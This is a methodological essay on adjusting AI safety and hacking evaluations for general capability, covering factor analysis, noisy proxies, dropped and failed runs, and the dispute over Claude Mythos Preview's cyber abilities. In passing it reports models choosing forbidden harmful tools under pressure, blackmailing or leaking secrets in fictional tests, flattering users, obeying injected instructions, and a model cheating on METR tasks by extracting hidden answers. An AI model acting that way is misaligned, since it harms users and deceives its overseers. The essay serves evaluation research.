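Developers seldom publish the sizes of leading models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adjusted for release date instead. The data come from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and cover 96 model configurations with results on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu first used factor analysis, a method similar to principal component analysis that focuses on the variance the benchmarks share. The leading factor accounted for 74.5% of that shared variance. Zhu then predicted each benchmark from release date, kept the residuals and repeated the analysis. The leading factor's share fell to 59.6%.

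The drop of 14.9 percentage points is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are compatible with no drop. The estimate rose to 24.1 points when Zhu counted each base model once instead of counting its reasoning settings separately. On a smaller set of models with known training compute, adjusting for both date and compute gave a drop of 9.3 points.

More importantly, adjusting for release date removes real improvements. Newer models have better data, algorithms and post-training. Release date doesn't cause these improvements but is correlated with them, and Zhu warns that the part linked to the date "contains real progress". Adjusting a hacking score for release date would show which of this summer's models is the most dangerous for its time, which could help in comparing companies' safeguards. It could not show whether this summer's models are more dangerous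 than last summer's, because the adjustment removes the trend over time.

Zhu's results also suggest that a dominant general factor does not prove that other measurements are redundant. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work, and they did not form their own factor under the rule Zhu set in advance. Yet when Zhu hid each of these benchmarks in turn and predicted it from the others, several factors explained 80.8% of the variation, while a single average explained 77.1%. The improvement was small, and it reversed with a different family of prediction methods. Still, a hacking benchmark could likewise fail to form its own factor and contain information that a general score misses.

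### Imperfect control

An adjustment can remove too little as well as too much. When the capability score measures general ability poorly, some of the effect of general ability remains in the adjusted results and can be mistaken for a discovery.

Suppose that dangerous capability has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, and that general ability has a correlation of 0.8 with release date, with newer models being more able. If nothing else connects dangerous capability to release date, the two will have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which should vanish once we hold general ability fixed. But nobody can observe general ability directly, so the analyst uses a proxy. Suppose the proxy has a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of its variance reflects true ability and the rest is unrelated noise.

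The proxy's correlation with true ability is the square root of 0.7, or 0.84. Its correlation with danger is therefore 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.75, and with date it is 0.8 × 0.84 = 0.67. The partial correlation between danger and date, holding the proxy fixed, is

(0.72 − 0.75 × 0.67) / √((1 − 0.75²) × (1 − 0.67²)) ≈ 0.44

The true value is zero. An analyst would report that newer models are becoming more dangerous in a way that general ability can't explain, and would be wrong. Better proxies help, but slowly:

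| Reliability of the proxy | Partial correlation that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.12 |
| 1.00 | 0 |

An analyst who knew the reliability could correct for it by dividing the product 0.75 × 0.67 by 0.7, which gives 0.72 and makes the numerator zero, as it should be. But the relevant reliability is rarely known. A vocabulary test may give nearly identical results each time it is repeated and still be an imperfect measure of general ability, because anything it measures that is unrelated to general ability counts as noise for this purpose. Real benchmark scores contain a lot of this noise. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that information about who had submitted a model explained about 9% of the variation relevant to its ranking, more than the model's architecture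 did.

### A creativity factor that survives removal

Removing a general capability score can easily mislead, as a study of creativity shows. Someone could use the same procedure to argue that a dangerous capability is separate from general ability. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested 83 models on 67 sets of creative tasks in six domains, from humour to scientific ideas. One factor explained 81.5% of the variance between models across the domains. To check that this factor wasn't just reasoning ability, they gave the models letter-string puzzles, which require working out a rule and applying it to a scrambled alphabet. They removed each model's puzzle score from its creativity results and extracted the factor again. It still explained 76.8% of the variance, and they concluded that creativity in language models is related to reasoning but separable from it.

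The puzzle score had a correlation of only 0.55 with overall creativity, so removing it could not have changed much. If creativity were just general ability, equally important in all six domains, and the puzzles measured it poorly, removing the puzzle score would reduce the factor's share to about 75%, by the same kind of calculation as above. This is very close to what Beaty and colleagues found, so the check can't show whether the factor is a separate creative ability or just general ability.

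The puzzles were a sensible choice because broader tests mix reasoning with knowledge. The check is adequate for the narrow claim that creativity is more than solving such puzzles. But a broader intelligence index had a correlation of 0.77 with creativity, and a test of whether creativity is separate from general ability should at least remove that index. Even then, about 64% of the standard deviation in creativity would remain if creativity and general ability were identical.

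Their experiments with prompts provide better evidence. Telling 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective" raised creativity scores about four times as much as switching on extended reasoning did in a different group of ten. Each model was compared with itself, so no proxy for general ability was needed. The experiment shows that the test responds to an instruction to be creative, but not why some models are more creative than others to begin with.

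### How many models are enough?

Most safety studies compare far fewer than 83 models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), with up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it will carry out harmful tasks.

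Results from the first seven models suggested a trade-off: those best at recognising harmless records in R-Judge tended to be the least safe on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Neither figure was adjusted for capability, and the change came entirely from adding models. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of them had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

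To adjust their results, Wang and colleagues combined two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, into one score. They then calculated partial rank correlations between the safety scores and several outside measures, controlling for the knowledge score. The knowledge score itself had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks. After they adjusted for it, none of the three safety benchmarks with enough models correlated significantly with task success, and the largest correlation was −0.23.

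This result leaves open whether the safety scores are related to how well an agent works. With 18 models, a true correlation has to be about 0.62 before a study has an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 equally often would take about 85 models. The researchers also say that meaningful associations remain possible.

Small samples and noisy proxies can therefore lead an analyst to opposite mistakes. In the worked example, the false correlation of 0.44 would usually go undetected with 18 models but would be obvious with several hundred. MMLU and GPQA are each very consistent, since one half of the questions ranks models almost exactly as the other half does. But they measure what a model knows, and an agent also needs to plan and use tools, so those skills remain in the residual.

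The one association that remained after the adjustment was between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The adjusted correlation was 0.72, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so agreement between them is not very surprising. Knowledge had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks in the first place (0.08), so there was little for the adjustment to remove. The audit also found that models with similar knowledge scores could differ enormously in how often they blackmailed someone or leaked secrets in fictional scenarios. Adjusting for capability is useful for finding such differences, since they may come from developers' choices.

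### When capability and propensity come apart

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tried to remove the effect of competence from the experiment itself. Each model received a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one that performed a dangerous act, such as breaking through access controls. The instructions forbade the harmful tool and described its consequences. The safe tool then failed every time, with an error message making clear that the model was not at fault, while a series of messages increasingly pressured the model to finish. Because the harmful tool did the difficult part, a model could choose to hack without knowing how.

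Models differed widely in how often they chose the harmful tool under pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 79.0% of cases. OpenAI's o4-mini chose it in 15.8% of cases when the tool had an alarming name and 59.3% when it had an innocent one, although the warnings were the same. Sehwag and colleagues report that a model's general capability is "largely decoupled" from its propensity to choose the harmful tool. Subtracting a general capability score should therefore change these results little, whereas on WMDP it would remove most of the differences between models.

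Part of the contrast comes from the tests' design. WMDP measures a model's knowledge, while PropensityBench gives every model the same simulated power and measures how the model would use it. Not all propensity results are independent of capability, however. In *Safetywashing*, more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, with a correlation of −66.8% between capability and resistance to this. Wang and colleagues at first found that models with more knowledge were more prone to blackmail and leaking. The correlation between knowledge and safety was −0.44, but it weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the sample from 21 models to 40.

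Even if propensity had no connection with capability, the risk from a model acting on its own would still grow as models improved. Suppose an old model and a new one each attempt a harmful shortcut in 20% of cases, but the old one succeeds in 10% of its attempts and the new one in 90%. The old model causes harm in 2% of cases and the new one in 18%. They would appear equally risky in a test where both are given a working tool.

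## Hacking ability: distance from trend and absolute ability

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company kept it from general release. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix software flaws. Commentators soon disagreed about whether the model was exceptional. Some judged it against the pace of recent progress, some against models of similar size or general ability, and some against what it takes to break into a network. The model looks unremarkable by some of these standards and alarming by others.

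### Epoch AI's hacking index

A hacker has to find a weakness in software, called a vulnerability, and then develop a way to take advantage of it, called an exploit. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one score per model, using a modified version of the method behind Epoch's general index. It then fits a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of this trend (90% interval 3 to 13), meaning that it scored what the line predicts for a model released 7 months later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out two weeks after Mythos Preview was announced, was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5).

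This comparison controls for calendar time, as Zhu's adjustment for release date did, and not for general capability.

The size of the lead depends on how models are dated. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog analysis from May 2026, notes that it dates Mythos Preview from its announcement but other models from their general release. Dating Mythos Preview two months later would cut its lead by two months without changing its abilities.

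A model can also be exactly on trend and far more dangerous than its predecessors. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long hacking tasks would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports an estimate from February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, two models released a year apart could both be exactly on trend, with residuals of zero, while the newer one completed tasks almost six times as long.

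The estimated trend has also become steeper. In November 2025 the institute had put the doubling time at 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both the old and new trends, but any given model looks less exceptional against the steeper one. If hacking ability keeps accelerating and evaluators keep updating the trend, each new model may seem fairly ordinary.

### General capability at the time

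In the system card for Mythos Preview (its published safety assessment), Anthropic reports its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. On this index, general capability had started rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic split the earlier and later periods. The model's exact score is uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that the model was 5 to 7 months ahead of the trend for earlier Anthropic models.

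Mythos's lead in general ability was smaller when compared with models from every company. Benjamin Todd noted that Epoch AI had released no official general score for it, so *How good is Mythos?* estimated one from public results. The estimates ranged from about 160 to 161.5, which is one or two months ahead of trend, although the uncertainty ranges from one month behind to 4.5 months ahead. Earlier Claude models had tended to score below OpenAI's, so a model that caught up would look like a much bigger jump for Anthropic than for the industry.

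Subtracting the general lead from the hacking lead of 7 months gives a rough idea of what an adjustment for general capability would leave:

| Comparison for general capability | General lead (months) | Hacking lead left over (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Anthropic models, on Anthropic's index | 5 to 7 | 0 to 2 |
| Models from all companies, on Epoch AI's index | 1 to 2 | 5 to 6 |

The second row is the closer match because Epoch AI's hacking trend also covers several companies. But the intervals in both rows are too wide to tell whether Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking for its general ability.

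A direct comparison with GPT-5.5 suggests that it was, modestly. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 a general score of 158.7, about 2 to 3 points below the estimates for Mythos Preview. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, that is roughly two months of progress. The gap between the two models in hacking is about three and a half months, after allowing for their different release dates.

The adjusted figure would help show whether the model's hacking ability came from special training, as in the "contingent" world described earlier, or from general ability, as in the "deep" one. Anthropic's own account points to general ability. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that the company did not explicitly train the model to hack, and that the model's skills followed from "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

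Outsiders cannot check that account, but the trends before Mythos Preview are consistent with it. AISI calculates from METR's tests that the length of software engineering tasks models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to the 4.7 months for hacking tasks. If an evaluator divided the hacking task length by the software task length to measure hacking "beyond general programming skill", the result would fall by about a fifth each year, even though the length of hacking tasks models can complete would grow almost sixfold each year.

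If Carlini and colleagues are right, Anthropic's training improvements made the model better at hacking by making it more competent in general, so general competence is a mediator. Adjusting for it would be overcontrol when deciding whether to release the model, because the model's excellence at repairing code does not help the people whose networks are at risk.

### The case that the model was overhyped

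*How good is Mythos?* makes the most careful case that Mythos Preview was roughly on trend at hacking itself. It pooled the public hacking evaluations available in May and estimated that Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead. Even the 90th-percentile estimate for Mythos Preview was only 2.6 months ahead. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored similarly on AISI's expert-level tasks, at 71.4% and 68.6% respectively.

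A month later, Epoch AI estimated 7 months. Part of the disagreement came from confusion over versions of Mythos Preview. Several outside evaluators had tested an early version, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners a much stronger version.

The other problem was saturation, where models score so close to the maximum that a benchmark can no longer distinguish them. Two models might score 38% and 62% on a test of suitable difficulty. On a much easier test, the same difference in ability might produce scores of 95% and 98%, a gap small enough to attribute to chance, even though no one has adjusted the scores for anything.

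*How good is Mythos?* treats CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities in real software, as its strongest evidence against a large jump. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. But Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, partly because some of its descriptions are too vague to identify the right vulnerability. ExploitGym, a newer, harder benchmark, also has a practical ceiling well below 100%. Its developers estimate that only 60% to 70% of its vulnerabilities allow the kind of attack the test requires, so Epoch AI rescaled its scores before including them. Mythos Preview's biggest gains came on harder tests such as ExploitGym.

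Anthropic's results also show how much the measured gap between two models depends on the test. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83% and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 67%. When Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview known flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working exploits, while Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. The Firefox test exaggerates the gap. Anthropic found that almost every success relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla has since fixed, and the test left out some of the browser's defences.

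A badly chosen test can also make steady progress look sudden. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagines an AI that starts with an IQ of 100 and gains one point a year. On a test where every task requires an IQ of 120, it would score 0% for 20 years and then jump to 100%. Mowshowitz agrees but replies that sometimes the tasks beyond the threshold are the ones that matter. Taking over a computer network is a plausible example, because an attacker who completes most of the steps may still gain nothing.

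### A 32-step attack

AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, requires an attacker to complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates they would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the early version of the model, and AISI later tested the stronger one. AISI also used a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

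| Model | The Last Ones completed | Average steps (of 32) | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never | 16 | Never |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 attempts | 22 | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | – | Never |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 attempts | – | 3 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons, and AISI at first reported two successes for GPT-5.5, not three. Still, the early version of Mythos Preview completed only six more steps on average than Opus 4.6, and that was enough for it to sometimes take over the network, which Opus 4.6 never did.

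A simple calculation shows why general competence can have such a large effect on hacking. Suppose that a model must get all 32 steps right, and that it has the same chance of success at each step, whatever happened at the others. Its chance of completing the attack is then

chance of success = (reliability per step)³²

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
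| 85% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19.4% |
| 98% | 52.4% |
| 99% | 72.5% |

A model whose reliability per step improves from 95% to 99% might only have become better at keeping track of a plan or reading error messages, yet its chance of completing the attack nearly quadruples. By the same formula, completing 30% of attempts corresponds to a reliability of 96.3% per step, and completing 60% corresponds to 98.4%.

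Suppose an evaluator measures general competence by reliability per step and adjusts for it with a straight line. A line fitted to older models with 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% reliability predicts that a model with 99% reliability will complete 20% of its attacks, but the model completes 72%. The evaluator would report 53 percentage points of hacking ability that general competence cannot explain, although the model has no special talent for hacking. Including the new model in the fit would reduce its residual to 23 points, but the model with 95% reliability would then seem 17 points worse at hacking than its reliability predicts.

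Taking logarithms of both quantities corrects this error, because the logarithm of the success rate is exactly 32 times the logarithm of reliability. Every residual is then zero, and the evaluator can correctly conclude that general competence fully explains the success rate. The danger has still increased, because the success rate has risen from 19% to 72%.

Similar curves appear in real data. Epoch AI notes that where a benchmark's S-shaped curve is steep, "a little extra intelligence goes a long way". CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, counts only attacks completed from start to finish. Gemini 3 Pro completed none, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%. The two models were less than 5 points apart on the general index, about four months of progress at the recent pace. They come from different companies, so general capability may not be the only reason for the difference.

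The formula simplifies real attacks. In its best attempt, Opus 4.6 completed 28 of the 32 steps, and a few especially hard steps may have accounted for most of its failures. Models can also notice a mistake and try again. If a model with 95% reliability could retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, its reliability would rise to 99.75% and its chance of completing the attack from 19% to 92%. Two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bengio and colleagues still listed difficulty recovering from basic errors in longer workflows as a weakness of leading systems. Error recovery is a general competence, useful for almost any long task, and it may matter more to a long attack than any particular hacking trick.

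The retry calculation also shows how defenders could stop an attack. In a well-defended network, a failed step might alert someone who ends the attack before the model can try again. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already has access. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned in its internal tests by the model's ability both to exploit individual vulnerabilities and to combine the results into complete attacks.

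### Absolute ability

Mowshowitz argues that Mythos Preview was not a break in trend after accounting for its larger size and the time that had passed. This may well be correct as a description, but we can't hold size fixed when asking whether larger models are more dangerous, because size is the supposed cause. Mowshowitz also says that Anthropic's renewed ability to train larger models was itself "effectively a trend break".

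Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had called Mythos Preview "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He withdraws that line in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, conceding that Anthropic had not shown the model could break into well-hardened systems. But he maintains that society's response should depend on "its absolute ability and the trend we're on, not its relative ability". If GPT-5.5 was just as good, that would be more worrying, because it would mean dangerous hacking skills were spreading faster.

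I find that argument hard to resist where the decision is how quickly to strengthen computer security.

A company patching its software has to withstand the attacks that models can carry out, whether or not anyone expected those attacks yet. Relative ability matters more when deciding whether to withhold a particular model, because withholding it protects fewer people if attackers can already use another model that is equally good at hacking. For that decision, the model should be compared with the models attackers can get rather than with a trend line.

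Being ahead of trend is also temporary. If Epoch AI's trend line continued at the same slope, it reached Mythos Preview's score in November 2026, and by December the model was slightly behind trend. The model could still do everything to an unpatched network that it could do in April.

Other models have moved further ahead. On CyScenarioBench, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of the attacks, and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June, completed 36.7%. Anthropic reports in its system card for the later Mythos 5.1 that the model equals or exceeds Mythos 5 across the company's hacking tests and substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them.

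This level of ability may not stay limited to companies that can restrict access. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models at hacking. AISI has since measured smaller gaps, but cautions that they do not predict whether open-weight models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Search budget as a confounder

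Some adjustments in this dispute are appropriate, such as controlling for budget. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations disclosed each month. The total was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. This rise is weaker evidence than it looks that Mythos Preview was far better at finding vulnerabilities than earlier models, because Project Glasswing also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The credits led organisations both to use Mythos Preview and to search more, so budget confounds the relationship between the choice of model and the number of discoveries.

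Suppose an older model finds 10 vulnerabilities for every $1 million spent on searching and a new one finds 12. If an organisation switches to the new model and triples its spending from $1 million to $3 million, its discoveries rise from 10 to 36. That 260% increase is about the same as the real one in May, but the new model is only 20% better. These figures are invented and assume that discoveries grow in proportion to spending, but they show that we can learn little about the model from the surge alone.

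Unlike general competence, a search budget is not part of a model's ability, and anyone could give the older model the same budget. Adjusting for budget is therefore right when asking whether Mythos Preview finds more vulnerabilities than its predecessors would have with the same budget. An estimate of how the whole Glasswing programme affected the number of known vulnerabilities should not make this adjustment, because the extra spending is part of the programme's effect.

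The Firefox figures show how hard it is to separate these causes afterwards. Wiblin estimates that Mozilla fixed about 25 security bugs a month in 2025, then about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when it had Opus 4.6 and a new harness (the software that directs a model through the code). In April it fixed 423, and Mythos Preview found well over 200 of them. Wiblin infers that both the harness and the new model made a large difference. This is plausible, but the monthly totals do not show how much more searching took place in April.

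Carlini and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by running each model once on roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 minor crashes, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also gained full control of ten programs, while the other two models gained full control of none. Epoch AI notes that the test measures exploitation as well as discovery, so it does not isolate the ability to find vulnerabilities.

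However, the same number of runs can cost different amounts. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token (the small units of text that models process) as Opus 4.6. If both used the same number of tokens per run, Opus 4.6 found more minor crashes per dollar. That would not make Opus 4.6 as dangerous to the ten programs, because finding minor crashes, however many, is not equivalent to taking control.

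Other evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding vulnerabilities. The security startup AISLE says even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, which is heavily audited and which its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in discovery probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. These improvements could still save a lot of human work.

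A fixed token budget can understate a model's absolute ability. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures trends, so that it can compare old and new models. Even under this limit, Mythos Preview succeeded every time at the six longest tasks, and without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a trend. In the simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that recent models would probably improve with more. A release committee needs results from the larger budget, because a determined attacker can pay for more tokens.

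## Runs in which the model fails at the basics

In some runs of a hacking test, the model never gets as far as hacking. It returns an empty reply, writes its command in a format the software can't read, or never works out how to open the terminal. The evaluator has to decide how to score these runs. She can count them as safe because nothing harmful happened, drop them and calculate the score from the others, or fix the failure, for example by correcting the format, and run the test again.

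Suppose an older agent and a newer one each make 100 attempts at tasks in which they could leak a customer's data. The older agent manages to act in 20 runs and leaks data in 10 of them. The newer agent manages to act in 90 and leaks data in 27. (The numbers are invented.)

| Treatment of failed runs | Older agent's rate of harm | Newer agent's rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 10% | 27% |
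| Drop them | 50% | 30% |
| Repair them and run again | 10% to 90% | 27% to 37% |

The last row contains ranges because nobody knows what the agents would do in the repaired runs. The older agent might leak data in anywhere from none to all of its 80 repaired runs.

Counting failed runs as safe measures how much harm each agent does as it stands, which matters to a company choosing which one to install today. Dropping those runs measures how often the agent does harm when it is able to act, which is closer to a measure of propensity. Repairing the basic failures shows how much harm to expect once they are gone, as they might be after a software update or when a skilled criminal uses the agent.

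A simple formula connects the first two rows:

chance of harm = chance of being able to act × chance of harm when able

Total harm is 0.20 × 0.50 = 10% for the older agent and 0.90 × 0.30 = 27% for the newer one. Ability has risen by a factor of 4.5 and harm when able has fallen by a factor of 0.6, so total harm has risen by a factor of 2.7. The developer could truthfully announce that its agent now leaks data less often when it is able to act, even though its customers suffer nearly three times as many leaks. To do no more harm than the older agent, the newer one would have to leak data in at most 11% of the runs in which it can act.

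The formula treats a failed run as harmless. But an agent that misreads the screen and deletes the wrong folder has failed at the basics and still done damage, so the evaluator would have to count such accidents separately.

### Phone agents that do nothing useful

In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both parts of the formula for eight AI agents that operate smartphones. From recordings of people using more than 130 Chinese apps, they collected 700 moments when the next action could do harm, and could score 684 of them automatically. In one case, the user has asked for a song and the screen shows a page selling a subscription. The safe action is to stop and ask the user, and the unsafe one is to tap the button and pay. An agent may also do neither, for instance by tapping somewhere irrelevant.

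| Agent | Success at ordinary phone tasks | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful | Safe, when it took either action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |

When Gemini avoided harm, it usually did so by doing the right thing, while AutoGLM usually just did nothing relevant. An evaluator who recorded only unsafe actions would miss this difference and rank AutoGLM slightly ahead.

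Across the eight agents, general competence, measured by success at ordinary phone tasks, had a correlation of 0.906 with the first part of the formula, how often an agent took either the safe or the unsafe action. Its correlation with the second part, how often the action was safe when the agent took one, was only 0.239. Eight agents are too few to conclude that the second part is unrelated to competence, since the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.239 runs from about −0.56 to 0.81.

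Tang and colleagues also withheld the screenshot from five models on a set of 200 moments. The average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, while the rate of doing nothing useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. Counting failed runs as safe therefore makes the models look about three times safer without the screenshot. Excluding those runs removes almost all of the difference, because the safe share of the remaining actions rises only from about 80% to about 82%.

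An agent may do nothing useful for reasons other than incompetence, however. When the researchers told the agents they could act without asking wherever the user's instruction already authorised it, the rate rose from 38.0% to 51.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and fell slightly for GPT-5.5. The scoring also compares each action with one safe and one unsafe reference answer, so it may treat a sensible alternative as useless. The researchers found 98 cases in which an agent consulted the user when the reference answer was something else. Counting all 98 as safe changed the two correlations only to 0.873 and 0.192.

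### The runs that remain are a different set

Dropping failed runs compares a weak model and a strong one on different tasks, even though it seems to put them on an equal footing. In the invented example, the older agent could act only on the 20 easiest tasks, whereas the newer agent's 90 include many harder ones. Suppose the newer agent leaked data in 12 of those 20 easy tasks and in 15 of the other 70. That could happen if a leak takes one careless tap in the easy tasks and several deliberate steps in the hard ones. On the tasks both agents can handle, the newer one would then leak more often, at a rate of 60% against 50%. Its overall rate of 30% looks better only because it includes tasks where leaking is harder.

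Statisticians call this problem truncation by death. In a trial that measures patients' quality of life after a year, the patients who died have no quality of life to measure. If the drug keeps some very ill people alive, they lower the average among the survivors, and a drug that harmed nobody can appear to make life worse. Random assignment made the two groups comparable at the start, but selecting only the survivors after treatment undoes this. Similarly, whether a model is able to act in a run depends on both the model and the difficulty of the task. This makes the ability to act a collider, so keeping only the runs in which the model could act distorts the comparison.

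In the phone study, the remaining runs differ considerably between models. About 90% of AutoGLM's relevant actions came from two of the five kinds of situation, those that called for refusing a harmful instruction or asking the user to confirm. For Gemini the share was 67%. AutoGLM took no relevant action in any of the 77 moments that involved traps such as deceptive pop-ups, so its safety there is unknown. This difference in mix doesn't explain why Gemini scores higher, since reweighting Gemini's results to match AutoGLM's mix would only move its conditional safety from 86% to about 88%. The set of moments matters much more for MobileAgent. On 102 moments where the safe and unsafe actions were both taps, on clearly separate parts of the screen, it chose safely in 80.0% of the cases where it took either action, compared with 31.4% overall. Its tendency to carry out harmful instructions explains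 only part of this difference, because its overall figure would still be about 49% without those cases.

Comparing the two invented agents only on tasks that both can handle, as suggested earlier for the political messages, would correctly show 10 leaks by the older agent and 12 by the newer one. But it would leave out the 70 tasks that only the newer agent can handle, where 15 of its 27 leaks occur. It would also require several runs of each task, since an agent may succeed once by luck.

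Dropping runs can also leave too little evidence about the hardest tasks, as METR (2026) found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Cheating is different from failing at the basics, but METR faced a similar choice about how to treat the runs.

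| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Dropping the cheating runs left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. How METR counted cheating mattered far less for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for which it estimated 2 hours 42 minutes when cheating counted as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted as success.

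### Empty replies that count as safe

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a framework for testing dangerous capabilities and apply it to 12 commercial models in chemistry and biology. In the defence test, an automated adversary presses a model for hazardous information over five rounds, and an AI judge scores the model's resistance out of 100. An empty reply earns close to full marks. In the multiple-choice knowledge test, an empty reply counts as a wrong answer. A model that returns empty replies therefore appears less dangerous on both tests, because it seems to resist the adversary and to know less.

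Claude Opus 4.8 returned nothing in 78.6% of its turns and scored 99.6 for defence. If the scenarios in which it never replied had scored zero, its average would have been 23.7. Jin and colleagues infer that a filter between the model and the user removed the replies, so the empty turns were probably caused by a safeguard and not by a failure of the model. If so, counting them as safe is correct when measuring what the public can get from the service, but not what a thief could get from a stolen copy of the model, because the thief wouldn't have to run the filter.

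The researchers also averaged the scores from only the scenarios with no empty replies. Claude Opus 4.8 still scored 98.5, but only 57 of the 298 scenarios qualified, and the filter may have let those through because they were the mildest. The older Claude Opus 4's score fell from 89.9 to 69.4, which suggests that its good score was due in large part to the filter.

FUSE uses the same kind of formula as the one used for the leaking agents, but with severity in place of the chance of harm. On a separate set of 200 questions, the researchers multiplied how often a model complied by the average harmfulness of its answers when it complied. They used separate questions because a model that resisted nearly every attack in the defence test would have given too few harmful answers to grade.

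GPT-3.5-Turbo complied every time with an average severity of 69.6, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro complied in 89.5% of cases with an average severity of 77.1. Multiplying compliance rate by severity gives almost equal expected harm, 69.6 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 69.0 for DeepSeek, although DeepSeek would look clearly more dangerous if only the answers were counted. The AI judge's harm scores were about 18 points higher than those of three human experts, so they are better for comparing models than for measuring absolute risk.

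Even that comparison depended on how the researchers treated missing answers. When they assumed these would have been as harmful as the answers they could see, Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 63.9 to 77.2 and overtook GPT-3.5-Turbo.

### Bounds for the missing runs

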